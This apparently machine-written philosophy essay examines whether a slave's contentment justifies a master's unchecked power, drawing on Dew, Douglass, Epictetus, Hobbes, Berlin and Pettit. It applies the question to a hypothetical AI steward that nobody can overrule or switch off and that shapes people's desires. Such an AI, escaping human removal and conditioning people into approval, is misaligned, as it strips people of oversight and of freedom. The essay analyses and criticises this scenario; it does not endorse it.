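# The contented-slave problem: can satisfaction justify unchecked power?

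## What the contented-slave problem asks

The contented-slave problem is a puzzle in political philosophy over what a person's satisfaction can show about someone else's power over him. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The law lets the master do almost anything to the slave, including whipping him, selling him, or sending his children to another state, and no court will hear a complaint. The master has never used this power harshly and has no wish to, and the slave sincerely likes both his master and his own life. The puzzle is whether the slave is free, and whether his contentment counts in the master's favour.

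The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* emphasizes the master, a well-meaning owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone, although he "might start whipping them just for the heck of it". The encyclopedia's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) emphasizes the slave, who is perfectly contented and therefore able to satisfy every desire she has. The stock case is hard because it combines the master's kindness with the slave's contentment, but either can occur without the other. A slave who has known nothing else may be content under a brutal master, and a slave with a mild master may still plan his escape.

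Contentment, or satisfaction, here means a person's sincere approval of his own life and circumstances, however that approval came about. Power is unchecked when its holder can intervene in people's choices and those people cannot effectively contest, limit or remove that power. The kind master has unchecked power over the slave even if he never uses it.

### Three questions, and two kinds of vindication

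People who argue about the case tend to conflate three questions: whether the slave is free, whether his life goes well, and whether his contentment counts in the master's favor. These questions can have different answers. The slaves of a gentle master are better off than the slaves of a cruel one, but it would be odd to conclude that they are freer. A man who gains his freedom and then goes hungry is freer than he was but worse off. Being free and being happy are logically independent, and a happy person may feel free without being so.

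Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and became a leading abolitionist, distinguished freedom from welfare in 1855 when he wrote, looking back, that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". A kind master improves the slave's life by doing away with incidents such as whippings and short rations, but he still owns the slave.

The question about the master is also separate. A slave may be content because he has a decent master, expects very little, or has a sunny temperament. Even if the master is decent, we need a further argument to show that a decent man may own people.

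The claim that contentment vindicates the master's power could mean two things. It could mean that contentment removes what is wrong with the power. If the only objection to having power over others is that it thwarts them or makes them miserable, then a slave who is neither thwarted nor miserable has nothing to object to. One can argue for this from freedom (the slave does everything he wants to do, so he is free) or from welfare (his life goes well, and arrangements should be judged only by how well people's lives go, a view philosophers call welfarism). The claim could also mean that contentment is evidence that the master is good, much as thriving patients are evidence of a competent doctor.

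These two claims fail in different ways. If the slave is content only because he has learned to want little, that damages the claim about evidence, since he would have been just as content under a worse master. Similarly, a patient's recovery is not evidence of a doctor's skill if the patient would have recovered anyway. The claim about removal is not yet damaged, because someone who holds it can reply that the slave's contentment is what matters, whatever its cause. Proof that the master is a saint would settle the claim about evidence, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks that owning a slave is wrong in itself.

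### Two doors

Whether the slave is free depends on what freedom is, and three conceptions matter here. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2009) explains them in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* with an image borrowed from the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who described a person's freedom in terms of how many doors are open to him. Suppose that on a Sunday the slave has two doors in front of him, one leading to the chapel and the other to the road into town. He wants to go to chapel.

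1. Freedom as non-frustration, which Pettit finds in Thomas Hobbes: you are free in the choice if the door you push is open.
2. Freedom as non-interference, which is Berlin's view: you are free in the choice if both doors are open, including the one you do not want.
3. Freedom as non-domination, which is Pettit's own view: you are free in the choice if both doors are open and there is no doorkeeper, that is, nobody with unchecked power to close one.

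In Pettit's version of the door image, somebody can close a door by locking it, jamming it, or hiding the fact that it exists. The doors stand for a person's options, and interference means deliberately removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it. A master who tells his slave that a dry road is flooded has therefore interfered with him, just as he would have by locking him in.

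Suppose the master now locks the door to the road, and the slave walks to chapel without noticing. He is free by the standard of non-frustration, because the door he pushed was open, but not by Berlin's standard of non-interference, because the master has closed another door. If the master then unlocks the road door and keeps the key with no intention of using it, the slave is free by Berlin's standard too. By Pettit's standard, he was unfree the whole time, because the master could lock the door whenever he chose.

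The slave's contentment and the master's kindness therefore matter differently under each definition of freedom. If freedom is non-frustration, contentment is enough to make the slave free, because a man who wants only what he is allowed to have is never frustrated. If freedom is non-interference, his contentment is irrelevant, and his freedom depends on how far the master's kindness goes. Historically it did not go very far, since a Maryland planter who let his slaves leave for Pennsylvania would soon have had none. If freedom is non-domination, neither contentment nor kindness makes the slave free. Berlin rejected the Hobbesian view because wanting less does not make a person free. Pettit rejects Berlin's view because even a kind master still has power over the slave.

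### The happy slave as a defence of slavery

The contented slave was a political argument before it was a seminar example. In the winter after Nat Turner's revolt of 1831, members of the Virginia legislature proposed gradual emancipation and deportation. According to House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, that debate prompted a long reply from Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, and the reply reached even more readers when it was reprinted in the 1852 collection *The Pro-Slavery Argument*.

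In *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* (1832), Dew was answering Thomas Jefferson, who had described slavery as unremitting despotism on one side and degrading submission on the other. Dew replied that the slaves of a good master were his most devoted friends, and that no merrier being existed on earth than the American slave. Since the slave was happy, and happiness is "the great object of all animated creation", Dew argued that there was no reason to disturb his contentment by giving him "a vain and indefinite desire for liberty", which he could not understand and which would make him wretched. The argument relies heavily on racism, since Dew needed the premise that liberty was beyond the slave's comprehension, but its basic structure does not depend on race. It is the welfare version of the claim that contentment removes what is wrong with power, because Dew argued that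 freedom would do the slave no good, not that the slave was already free.

Dew also used contentment as evidence. In the fuller text that circulated as *Professor Dew on Slavery*, he concluded from the slaves' cheerfulness that Jefferson was wrong to think slavery turned masters into unfeeling tyrants. Feudal vassals, he wrote, had been most faithful to their lords when they depended on them for everything, and their affection faded once the law came between them. He thought laws protecting slaves in the British West Indies had likewise left them restless and unhappy. He advised legislators not to interfere, which made contentment a reason for removing what checks there were on the master.

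Dew's evidence that slaves were happy came from legislators, a judge, a foreign traveller, and slaveholders he had talked with. He was writing within a year or so of an armed rising, which he blamed on one "demented fanatic" and a few ignorant followers. Some pages after describing slaves as merry, he calculated that a county of ten thousand whites and ten thousand blacks could keep up a patrol of two hundred men against insurrection. He thought the danger of revolt was exaggerated, but his calculation suggests that he wasn't relying on affection alone to prevent it.

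A generation later another Virginian, the lawyer George Fitzhugh, made the argument from freedom that Dew had not. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), he wrote that the slaves of the South were "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He meant that they were free from care. The master provided food, clothing, housing and fuel, whereas the wage labourer of the North went home from work to worry about all of them, and so was "more of a slave than the negro". Fitzhugh had a point about the insecurity of wage labour, which socialists of his day were also making, but it is a point about how well people's lives go, not about whether they are free. He also wrote that masters dared not take the vote of their slaves on how to govern them, and he expected the result to be constant holidays. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the slaves were content with their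 arrangements.

### Douglass's reply

*Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) does not mention Dew, but the end of its tenth chapter directly counters his argument. By that point in the story, Douglass was a skilled caulker in the Baltimore shipyards. He found his own work, made his own contracts, and earned as much as nine dollars a week, all of which he had to hand to his master, Hugh Auld. His life was far more comfortable than it had been. If Dew were right, Douglass should have been more contented, but he reports that each improvement in his condition made him want freedom more and set him planning how to get it.

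He explains that in his first shipyard about seventy-five men had ordered him around, and he had no time to think of anything except staying alive. Better treatment gave him slack periods between jobs, when his old ideas about freedom came back. From this he concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". The master must darken the slave's "moral and mental vision" until he can see no inconsistency in slavery and feels that it is right.

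The experience of one exceptional man cannot establish that no slave was ever sincerely content, and Douglass does not claim that it does. He describes how to make a slave contented, which presupposes that it can be done, and he objects to the method. Dew agreed with him about the facts, warning that once some philanthropist whispers to the slave that his position is degrading, "his happiness and his usefulness" are gone. Both men thought that a slave's contentment would not survive his thinking about his situation. Dew inferred that people should stop putting thoughts in the slave's head, while Douglass inferred that a man content in this way had already been deprived of his reason, and that his contentment was no credit to anyone.

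Neither of them considered a contentment that could survive reflection, and a defender of unchecked power today would want to claim exactly that.

### Sincerity, and the AI steward

Douglass's second reply to people like Dew was that much of the contentment they reported did not exist. He gives the evidence in the second and third chapters of the *Narrative*, which the Modern History Sourcebook reprints. Northerners told him that slaves must be happy because they sang. He answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Asking slaves directly was also unreliable. Colonel Lloyd, a Maryland planter, had so many slaves that he did not know them all by sight. He met one on the road and asked whose he was and whether his master treated him well. The man said that he belonged to Colonel Lloyd, who did not treat him well. Two or three weeks later an overseer told the man that he was being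 sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master, and he never saw his family again. Masters also sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought. Slaves who were asked about their condition therefore almost always said that they were contented and their masters kind.

This refutes Dew, but it doesn't answer the philosophical problem, because a master whom people only pretend to like has no contentment to appeal to. The hard case is when the contentment is real, so philosophers usually stipulate that it is.

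The same stipulation applies to the modern version of the case, in which a whole population takes the slave's place. Writers in the republican tradition, who regard dependence on another's will as the opposite of liberty, have long compared the slave to a colony whose imperial rulers govern it lightly but could govern it however they pleased. In the modern version, the empire is replaced by an AI steward, an AI system that governs a society for its benefit and that people cannot in practice overrule. It runs the hospitals, the courts and the budget, and it listens to complaints and often acts on them. Nobody can vote it out, appeal its decisions to a higher authority or switch it off. When asked, nearly all the people under it sincerely say that they approve of their lives and of the way the steward runs things.

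No such steward exists. The nearest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) is much smaller in scale. Some warehouses and delivery firms use software that assigns workloads, cuts the hours of workers who miss its targets and sometimes dismisses them. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. They lack the full contentment of people under the steward, but a company could withdraw the software, whereas no company could withdraw the steward.

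So nobody under the steward lies about how they feel, whether from fear or politeness, and the steward does not doctor the surveys. The case leaves open why they feel as they do. The steward may govern superbly, and it may have helped shape what they want. Douglass also recalls that, as a slave, he was often asked whether he had a kind master and could not remember ever saying no. He did not consider this lying, because he was comparing his master with other slaveholders in the neighbourhood. The stipulation of sincerity rules out answers given for fear of spies or the Georgia trader, but not an answer like his.

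## The case that contentment is enough

A defender of the kind master can say that the contented slave is free, or admit that the slave is unfree but deny that this harms him. The best-known argument that the slave is free comes from Epictetus, a former slave. He belonged to Epaphroditus, a freedman at Nero's court, and later taught Stoic philosophy at Nicopolis in western Greece.

### Epictetus on what nobody can take away

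The first chapter of the fourth book of *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments* is about freedom. Epictetus begins by defining a free man as someone who lives as he wishes and whom nobody can compel or hinder. Most people would accept this definition.

1. If somebody can hinder you in getting what you want, you are a slave.
2. Somebody can hinder you whenever you want a thing that other people, or fortune, can give or withhold.
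3. Almost everything people want is like this, including health, property, office, the lives of their children and the use of their own legs.
4. Your judgements and desires are different. Nobody can make you believe what seems to you false, or make you want what you do not want.
5. So if you want only to judge and desire well, you want nothing that anyone can withhold, and nobody can hinder you.

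The fourth step is the doubtful one, and Epictetus has an imaginary opponent attack it. The opponent objects that a man who threatens people with death or chains can make them want to do as he says. Epictetus answers that the threat works only on someone who minds death and chains. The opponent then objects that somebody may stop him from walking. Epictetus replies that such a person stops only the body, as he would stop a stone, and that walking was never in the opponent's control.

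If this is right, a slave can be freer than his master. Epictetus imagines telling a man who has been consul twice that he is no better than someone who has been sold three times, and expects to be hit for it. Yet the man courts rich old women for their money and kisses the hands of other people's slaves to get an office. If he becomes Caesar's friend, he sleeps badly because he may lose his head, whereas a slave at dinner with his master fears only a lashing. As soon as pirates had sold Diogenes the Cynic, he began telling his new owner how to dress and bring up his children. Epictetus thinks Diogenes was the real master in that house because he knew how to live, just as the man who can steer is master on a ship.

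Epictetus also concludes that a man who no longer regards his body and possessions as his own has no reason, for his own sake, to tear down the tyrant's fortress or drive out the guards, since their spears threaten only other people. The tyrant still has unchecked power, but this man wants nothing that the tyrant can use against him.

It is a powerful argument, but it does not apply to a slave who is content because his master is kind. For Epictetus, your master is anyone who can give or take away something you want. A slave who is content because he is well fed and isn't whipped still wants things his owner can take away. Epictetus advises against calling a man free just because he isn't complaining. He says we should find out what the man cares about and, if other people control it, call him "a slave who has a holiday in the Saturnalia", the Roman festival at which slaves could speak freely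 to their masters. The man's master is only away and will soon return. Epictetus also says that the more comfortably tame lions live, the more slavish their condition is. He anticipates Fitzhugh's claim that slaves were free from care, attributing it to an unhappy freedman who misses the days when somebody else fed him, clothed him and nursed him when he was ill.

Epictetus would have been no more impressed by a contented population. He tells a senator that having the same master as everyone else is no consolation, and adds that the people of Nicopolis also like to exclaim "By the fortune of Caesar, we are free". People who approve of an AI steward because its hospitals are excellent are in the same position. A population of Stoic sages would be free under the steward, but they would be equally free under a monster, so their freedom would be no credit to the steward. Such sages would also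 be rare. Epictetus himself, when asked whether he is free, says that he prays to be but still cares too much about his poor body.

### Hobbes and the locked tennis court

Thomas Hobbes asked much less of the contented man. His argument comes from a dispute with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, about free will. Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to action. A man tied to a chair lacks the liberty to walk, whereas a lame man lacks only the power, because what stops him is in himself. Hobbes had also said that a man is free until he finishes deliberating, and Bramhall thought the two statements contradicted each other. Suppose a man is deciding whether to play tennis and doesn't know that the door of the court is locked. He is free by the second statement because he is still deliberating, but the locked door is an external impediment, so he is not free by the first.

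Hobbes replied that the locked door is not yet an impediment. A door impedes a man only if it opposes something he is trying to do, and a man who has not decided to play tennis is not trying to get in. If he decides against playing, the door never hindered him.

Hobbes was discussing deliberation here rather than government, but his point about the tennis court also applies to a closed border, which does not hinder a subject who never wants to leave. By the standard of non-frustration, a subject who never wants anything his ruler forbids is completely free, however much the ruler forbids. The ruler's power to forbid more makes no difference either. Pettit (2005), in *Liberty and Leviathan*, credits Hobbes with persuading later thinkers that people lose freedom only when somebody uses a power to interfere with them, and not when somebody merely has that power, even if it is unchecked. Pettit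 adds that Hobbes's successors would not have found his reasons for this plausible. Berlin, for example, would have counted the locked tennis court as a loss of freedom.

Hobbes's argument covers the ordinary contented slave because it requires only that nobody *is* thwarting him, whereas Epictetus requires that nobody *could*. As a result, freedom in Hobbes's sense can disappear overnight. A slave who has been happy to stay on the plantation all year may wake up wanting to see the town, and he is now unfree, although the gate has been locked the whole time and his master has done nothing new.

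A ruler could also produce this kind of freedom deliberately. Hobbes tells Bramhall that outside causes that take away a man's endeavour are not impediments, because no endeavour is left for them to oppose. A ruler who trains his subjects from childhood never to think of leaving is such a cause, so by Hobbes's definition he has not hindered them. An AI steward that was good at shaping what people want could make everyone under it perfectly free by the same definition, without removing any restriction on them.

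Some philosophers accept that a person can become freer by wanting less, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Macmurray, a twentieth-century Scottish philosopher, as an example. Berlin thought this conclusion was a reason to reject the definition of freedom that implies it. But the position is at least consistent, and anyone who says that the contented slave is literally free will probably have to accept something like it.

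### Judging a ruler by results

A defender of unchecked power can concede that the slave is not free and still ask what the slave is missing. The defender may say that government exists for the sake of the people it governs, so if their lives go well, it has done its job, whoever holds the power and whether or not anyone can take it away.

The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended the first part of this argument, that we should judge political power by its results. He calls this view instrumentalism in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019). It holds that we should set up and keep whichever system of government would have the best consequences, as measured by impartial moral principles. A regime, on this view, is "a tool", and nobody has a basic right to a share in running it. His *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) opens with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play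 *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, "things belong to people who are good for them", which instrumentalists apply to political power.

Arneson's main example involves five strangers stuck high on a mountain, on a slope so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are beginners. The beginners propose that everyone have an equal say in choosing the route, since it affects everyone equally. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, get their way. Arneson sides with the mountaineers. He thinks that nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes the decision worse and causes serious, avoidable harm to others.

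Arneson changes the example to answer some obvious objections. One is that the danger of death may be so great that it hides a weak right to a vote, so he makes the snow soft. A mistake now means broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and he still sees no such right. Another is that people should perhaps put up with autocracy only in an emergency, so he makes the mountain so tall that the climbers spend the rest of their lives descending it. He doesn't think this weakens the case for the experts. A third is that living so close to a boss may be degrading. He grants that it might be, but says politics is different because we rarely meet the people who govern us. He doesn't feel personally bullied by legislators who pass bills he dislikes, and he attributes this more to never having contact with them than to having had a vote.

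The example suits the AI steward better than it suits the slaveholder. The mountaineers are getting everybody down the mountain, whereas a planter who sends his slaves into the fields is making money from them. An impartial judge of consequences would count the slaves' interests as heavily as the planter's, and would rate slavery very poorly. That objection doesn't apply to a steward that governs for its people's benefit. But Arneson says experts have no *right* to rule, because putting them in charge might produce better laws and still make people's lives worse. So he would not accept superior knowledge alone as grounds for the steward's rule.

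Arneson does not think any of this makes a case for autocracy today, and he says he favours democracy on instrumental grounds. His test is also comparative, so a survey of how satisfied people are under the steward would not settle the matter. They might be very satisfied and still be worse off than under some other government. He adds that if a state can survive only by unjustly restricting people's liberty, it should give way and let another replace it. That is reasonable to ask of a party or a king, but if a steward that nobody can remove refused, nobody could force it to give way. An instrumentalist therefore has to count the chance of being stuck with a bad ruler among the consequences of installing one that can't be removed.

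A larger gap separates instrumentalism from the claim that contentment is enough. Arneson says that an instrumentalist need not be a welfarist. Someone could agree that governments are tools but think they are tools for protecting rights, or for making people one another's equals, and so condemn the steward however happy everyone was. To conclude that contentment is enough, we have to add two premises that Dew took for granted: that the only results that matter are how well people's lives go, and that a person's life goes well if he is content with it.

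### Taking satisfied people at their word

One argument that contentment settles how well a life is going is that denying this seems insulting. Suppose a man says that he likes his life, and a philosopher who has never met him replies that he is oppressed without realizing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some liberals think that respecting people means taking their choices at face value, without investigating the thinking behind them. If we extend this to people's opinions of their own lives, then telling satisfied people that they are oppressed overrides their judgement about the subject they know best.

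Berlin explained well what can happen when people stop following this rule. The encyclopedia illustrates his account with a woman who drives across town to buy cigarettes before the shop closes, although the detour will make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. We might naturally say that her real self wants to catch the train. Somebody else can then claim to know what her real self wants better than she does, and to be liberating her when he forces her to act on it. Berlin thought that anyone who accepted this reasoning could "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and bully them on behalf of their real selves. He was thinking of twentieth-century dictators, but rebels who shut down the steward in the name of freedom, against the wishes of nearly everyone living under it, would be reasoning in much the same way.

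I think the argument from respect works well against the rebels but badly against the philosopher. The philosopher doesn't override a man's judgement by telling him that nobody should own him, because the man can disagree. Dew wanted to protect slaves from philanthropists who might whisper to them about their position, and it would be strange to call that respect for the slaves' judgement. A man may also be the best authority on whether he enjoys his life without being any authority on whether somebody else is entitled to control it. He may not have chosen the arrangement he approves of, and the slave certainly didn't choose his.

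The argument is also awkward for the steward's defenders. If people's judgement deserves deference when they are satisfied, it presumably deserves the same deference when they are not. The defenders can cite every satisfied citizen in the steward's favour, but citizens cannot remove it, however many of them become dissatisfied.

### How much contentment has to be worth

The case succeeds only if contentment is all that matters to how well a life goes. If it were one good among several, a contented slave might still lack others, such as knowledge or achievement, and we would have to ask whether his contentment made up for the lack.

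The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner comes close to giving contentment this much weight. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a life goes well for the person living it when that person finds it satisfying by his own standards. An expert can't overrule that person's judgment with a list of things that ought to have made him happy. Although Sumner is a welfarist too, he doesn't side with those who think the contented slave has nothing to complain about, because he counts satisfaction as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous.

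His reasons come from the same idea that made satisfaction important, that it expresses a person's own verdict on his life. Consider a woman who is happy in her marriage because she believes her husband is devoted to her, when he is using her and sleeping with other people. She is satisfied with the marriage she thinks she has, but she hasn't judged her real one. Sumner doesn't require her to know everything, and her satisfaction would count if learning the truth wouldn't change her mind. Autonomy matters for a similar reason. If somebody has indoctrinated a person, or trained him since childhood to expect nothing, the standards by which he judges his life are not really his own, and the verdict belongs partly to whoever trained him.

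The slave whom Dew and Douglass described fails both conditions. His contentment was not informed, since both men thought it would end if he thought about his situation. It was also not autonomous if, as Douglass said, his master had produced it by keeping him from thinking. Sumner can agree that such a man is happy and still deny that his life is going well for him.

This concedes that bare contentment is not enough. A defender of bare contentment can instead insist that a satisfied life is a good one whatever the cause. But he must then accept that a ruler who put a tranquillizer in the water supply would do his people as much good as one who made them equally content by curing their diseases. He also loses the argument from respect, because deferring to a drugged man's approval would mean deferring to whoever drugged the man.

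How much Sumner's conditions demand of the steward depends on what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict test from another philosopher, John Christman, who proposes it as an account of positive liberty (roughly, control over one's own life), not of welfare. A woman who wants to live by the strict religious rules of her community is free, on this test, if she came to want this while she knew of other reasonable options, could have taken them, and weighed them rationally. If we applied the same test to approval of one's ruler, no slave could pass it, because he could not leave, and neither could anyone under a steward that cannot be removed. A welfarist who adopted this test would make freedom a condition of welfare, and so could no longer claim that only welfare matters and freedom can be ignored.

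A weaker test would require only that nobody had manipulated or indoctrinated the people. Some people under the steward might pass it, although if the steward also ran the schools and the archives, this would be hard to check. Suppose they do pass, and that they are still content when they know what the steward can do to them, what it has done, and how other societies live. Sumner would then have to say that their lives are going well, and a welfarist could object on their behalf only if some other arrangement would make their lives go better.

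## Isaiah Berlin's argument that wanting less does not make you free

A life can go well without being free, so even if Sumner is right about the welfare of contented people, he has not shown that they are free. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) argued that nobody becomes free by giving up the desires that other people would frustrate. He first delivered the essay in 1958 as his inaugural lecture in a chair of political theory at Oxford, and the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page on the history of the text calls it his most discussed and most contested work. The 1958 version defined freedom in a way that would have made the contented slave free, and Berlin changed that definition for the 1969 version.

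### The retreat to the inner citadel

The third part of the essay describes a man who wants happiness, power or knowledge and finds that nature, accident or other people can keep them from him. He can't defeat these forces, so he decides to stop wanting anything they can deny him. Berlin compares him to a ruler whose frontiers are too long to defend, and who pulls them in until nothing exposed is left to attack. A tyrant may threaten this man with prison or the death of the people he loves. If he no longer minds prison and has killed his natural affections, the tyrant can't bend him. He has retreated to what Berlin calls an inner citadel, his reason or his soul, where nobody can touch him.

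Epictetus taught this kind of freedom, and Berlin also attributes it to ascetics and Buddhist sages. He grants that self-denial may bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength, but he doesn't see how it can bring more liberty. Suppose a man has a painful wound in his leg. He can stop the pain by healing the wound, or he can cut off the leg and train himself to want nothing that requires it, though he will no longer be able to walk.

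Berlin also imagines a man who escapes an enemy by going indoors and locking every entrance. He may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but hardly freer than if he had beaten the enemy. If he keeps retreating into smaller and smaller spaces, he will suffocate. Anyone alive can be hurt, so a person who tried to destroy everything through which he could be hurt would end up killing himself. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, treats this as central to Berlin's thought. On Spisiak's reading, liberty for Berlin always concerns the absence of obstacles to choice, and renunciation gives a captive only metaphorical freedom while he remains literally unfree.

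Berlin calls the doctrine a sublime form of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In the Stoic version, "what I cannot be sure of, I cannot truly want". Epictetus would have thought the comparison unfair. The fox changes his mind because he can't reach the grapes, whereas a Stoic gives reasons for thinking that property and office were never worth much, and he would give the same reasons to a consul who had plenty of both. The comparison is much fairer to people who dismiss a desire because they can't satisfy it than to people who reason their way out of it. But Berlin's main point survives, because a man can be right that the grapes are worthless and still be unable to reach them.

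Losing a desire can be a relief. Plato reports Sophocles as saying that old age had freed him from the passion of love as if from a cruel master, and Berlin accepts that this experience is as real as escaping from a human tyrant. But nobody had been preventing Sophocles from doing anything. His trouble was his own passion, so it ended when the passion did. A slave who loses the wish to leave still has an owner who would stop him.

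Berlin tentatively suggests that people take up the idea of inner freedom when public life becomes unusually cruel or unjust. He connects the Stoic ideal in Greece with the fall of the independent democracies to Macedonian autocracy, and its appeal in Rome with the end of the Republic. He finds something similar in the small German principalities after the Thirty Years War, when the state of public life pushed people who valued human dignity into "a kind of inner emigration". His three examples are brief, and he doesn't look for cases where the idea spread in good times. Even if the pattern is real, it can't refute the Stoics, because a doctrine people adopt out of despair may still be true. But it helps explain why Berlin sees inner freedom as something people settle for.

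### The hidden persuader

Berlin attacks the definition of liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, which he says was in effect John Stuart Mill's. By this definition, a man who can do almost nothing he wishes can become free by getting rid of his wishes, and it shouldn't matter whether he does this himself or someone else does it to him. Berlin imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they lose their original wishes and embrace a way of life he has invented for them, and who by this definition has liberated them.

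Berlin adds in brackets that the tyrant might be a "hidden persuader" with customers instead of subjects. The journalist Vance Packard had published *The Hidden Persuaders*, a book about advertising, the year before the lecture. Berlin accepts that the conditioned subjects will feel free, just as Epictetus felt freer than his master, but he calls what the tyrant has created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

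Berlin grants that the feeling of freedom is real, so his argument applies to the hard case of the contented slave. Unlike the slaveholders Douglass described, Berlin's tyrant doesn't need to frighten anyone into praising him, and an honest survey would show that his subjects feel free. Berlin objects that the survey measures their feelings, which have changed while the restrictions have stayed the same.

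Berlin doesn't say why he calls the result of such conditioning the "antithesis" of freedom and not just a lack of it. One reason may be that conditioning also removes the most likely source of change. People who resent a locked gate may petition against it or climb over it, but they will do neither once they have lost all interest in leaving. The tyrant's rule is therefore more secure than if he had only locked the gate.

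### Berlin's correction and the open doors

In a review of the original lecture, the philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out that Berlin had made the same mistake as Mill. Berlin first described political liberty as the area within which a man can do what he wants. By that standard the tyrant's subjects were free, but later in the lecture Berlin insisted that they were not.

Berlin accepted the criticism in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*, the 1969 collection in which he republished the lecture, and he rewrote the lecture's opening definition. In the new version, liberty is the area within which a man "can act unobstructed by others", and he loses some of it when other people prevent him from doing something he could otherwise do. This definition doesn't mention what he wants, but Berlin keeps the old idea a little further on, where he says that what makes a situation oppressive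 is the part other people play in "frustrating my wishes".

The 1969 introduction explains the new definition with the image of open doors, which Pettit later borrowed. A person's freedom depends on how many doors are open, how wide they are open and where they lead, but not on whether the person wants to go through them. Someone who has every door open and prefers to stay at home is therefore no less free than a traveller. Berlin doesn't object to contentment, but he thinks it can't substitute for open doors.

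Berlin needs a way to decide which options matter most to a person's freedom. In a footnote to the lecture, he said that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how important the options are in his plan of life, and partly on how much his society values them. An AI steward could change both. Suppose it taught a whole population to regard foreign travel as pointless and then closed the border. Travel would play no part in anyone's plans and the public would not value it, so the closure would seem to take away hardly any freedom. This repeats the earlier mistake, because people could again lose less freedom by wanting less.

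To avoid this, Berlin has to judge how important a door is by something other than what the people behind it currently want. He comes closest when he says that everyone needs a minimum area of freedom, which a man can't give up without offending against "the essence of his human nature". But he admits that people may always disagree about what that essence is. On his view, it is clear whether the border is closed, but much less clear how much freedom people have lost if they would never have crossed it.

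### The prisoner who learns to like his cell

Pettit sets out the argument against freedom as non-frustration in six steps, using the example of a prisoner. Adaptation here means coming to want only what one is allowed to have. Option A is living outside the prison, and option B is staying in the cell.

1. Suppose that you are free in a choice between A and B as long as nobody interferes with the option you choose.
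2. The guards will stop you if you choose A, but not if you choose B.
3. If you want to live outside and try to do so, you are unfree in this choice.
4. If you wanted to stay in the cell and chose to, you would be free in it.
5. So you could make yourself free by adapting, that is, by getting yourself to want to stay, while the guards went on exactly as before.
6. That is absurd, so the supposition in the first step is false.

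The argument applies whenever someone has closed one of a person's options, since the person could always adapt to those that remain. If adapting can't make him free, then he is free in a choice only if every option is open, including the ones he doesn't want.

The first five steps are hard to dispute, but a committed Hobbesian will reject the sixth. He can say that the result seems absurd only because we are imagining a prisoner who secretly still wants to get out. If the man has really changed, nothing stops him from doing anything he would try to do, and the Hobbesian may ask what more he could need. The best answer is probably to consider what this view would let a jailer do. Suppose a court ordered a prison to set a man free, and the prison sent him a therapist who got him to like his cell. The man might be much happier, and the therapy might have been kind, but it would be strange to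 say that the prison had obeyed the order. If the Hobbesian agrees, he is using "free" in our sense when he reads the order and in his own sense when he describes the prisoner.

A prisoner can change his own desires, with full knowledge of what he is doing and without a tyrant or a therapist, and he will still be in prison. His case also counts against the view that doing what you wish is enough for freedom, provided that nobody has tampered with your wishes. That view can explain why the tyrant's subjects in Berlin's example are unfree, since the tyrant conditioned them, but it cannot explain why the prisoner is unfree.

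### Adaptation and expected interference

The same mistake can turn up in a formula. The philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson have proposed measuring how much interference a person can expect. For each option, we multiply the probability that the person will choose it by the probability that somebody will interfere if he does, and then we add the results:

expected interference = P(A) · P(Int if A) + P(B) · P(Int if B)

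The formula seems an improvement on counting only the interference that actually happens, because it takes into account that a man who is very likely to be stopped at the gate has something to complain about before he gets there.

Suppose a slave is choosing between the road into town and chapel. His master will interfere with probability 0.9 if he takes the road, and never if he goes to chapel. The slave chooses the road with probability 0.8 and chapel with probability 0.2, so his expected interference is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. The master then trains him never to want the road. The slave now chooses it with probability 0, and his expected interference drops to 0, although the master would still interfere with probability 0.9 if he took it.

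The table compares this with what would happen if the master left the slave's desires alone and became much more lenient.

| Situation | Chance the slave chooses the road | Chance of interference if he does | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| After partial training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| After full training | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No training, but a more lenient master | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

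Expected interference correctly predicts how often somebody will stop the slave, but it fails as a measure of unfreedom because P(A) depends on what the slave wants, and the master can change that. It would wrongly imply that full training does more for the slave's freedom than having a master who almost always lets him go to town.

One repair would be to keep using the probabilities from before the training, so that the trained slave still scores 0.72. This works for an adult whose desires the master changed last year, but a slave who grew up on the plantation, or somebody born under an AI steward that ran the schools, may never have had any untrained desires to use. Berlin's tyrant rules subjects who had "original wishes" to lose, but the subjects of a steward that had ruled for several generations might have none. The open-doors view avoids the problem by leaving out desires. It uses the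 0.9 and leaves out the 0.8, so the slave is as unfree after the training as before.

### When the persuader leaves the doors open

Berlin's correction deals with a tyrant who changes people's desires to fit the doors he has already shut, but it works less well against a persuader who shuts none. Suppose the steward leaves the border open, charges nothing for crossing it and tells the truth about the countries on the other side. It has also brought everyone up to feel slightly ill at the thought of leaving, so nobody goes. By the open-doors standard, these people are free to leave. Yet they are a lot like the conditioned subjects whom Berlin described as the antithesis of free. One could reply that a strong enough aversion is itself a shut door, but every upbringing leaves people with some aversions, and it is hard to say how strong one must be to count.

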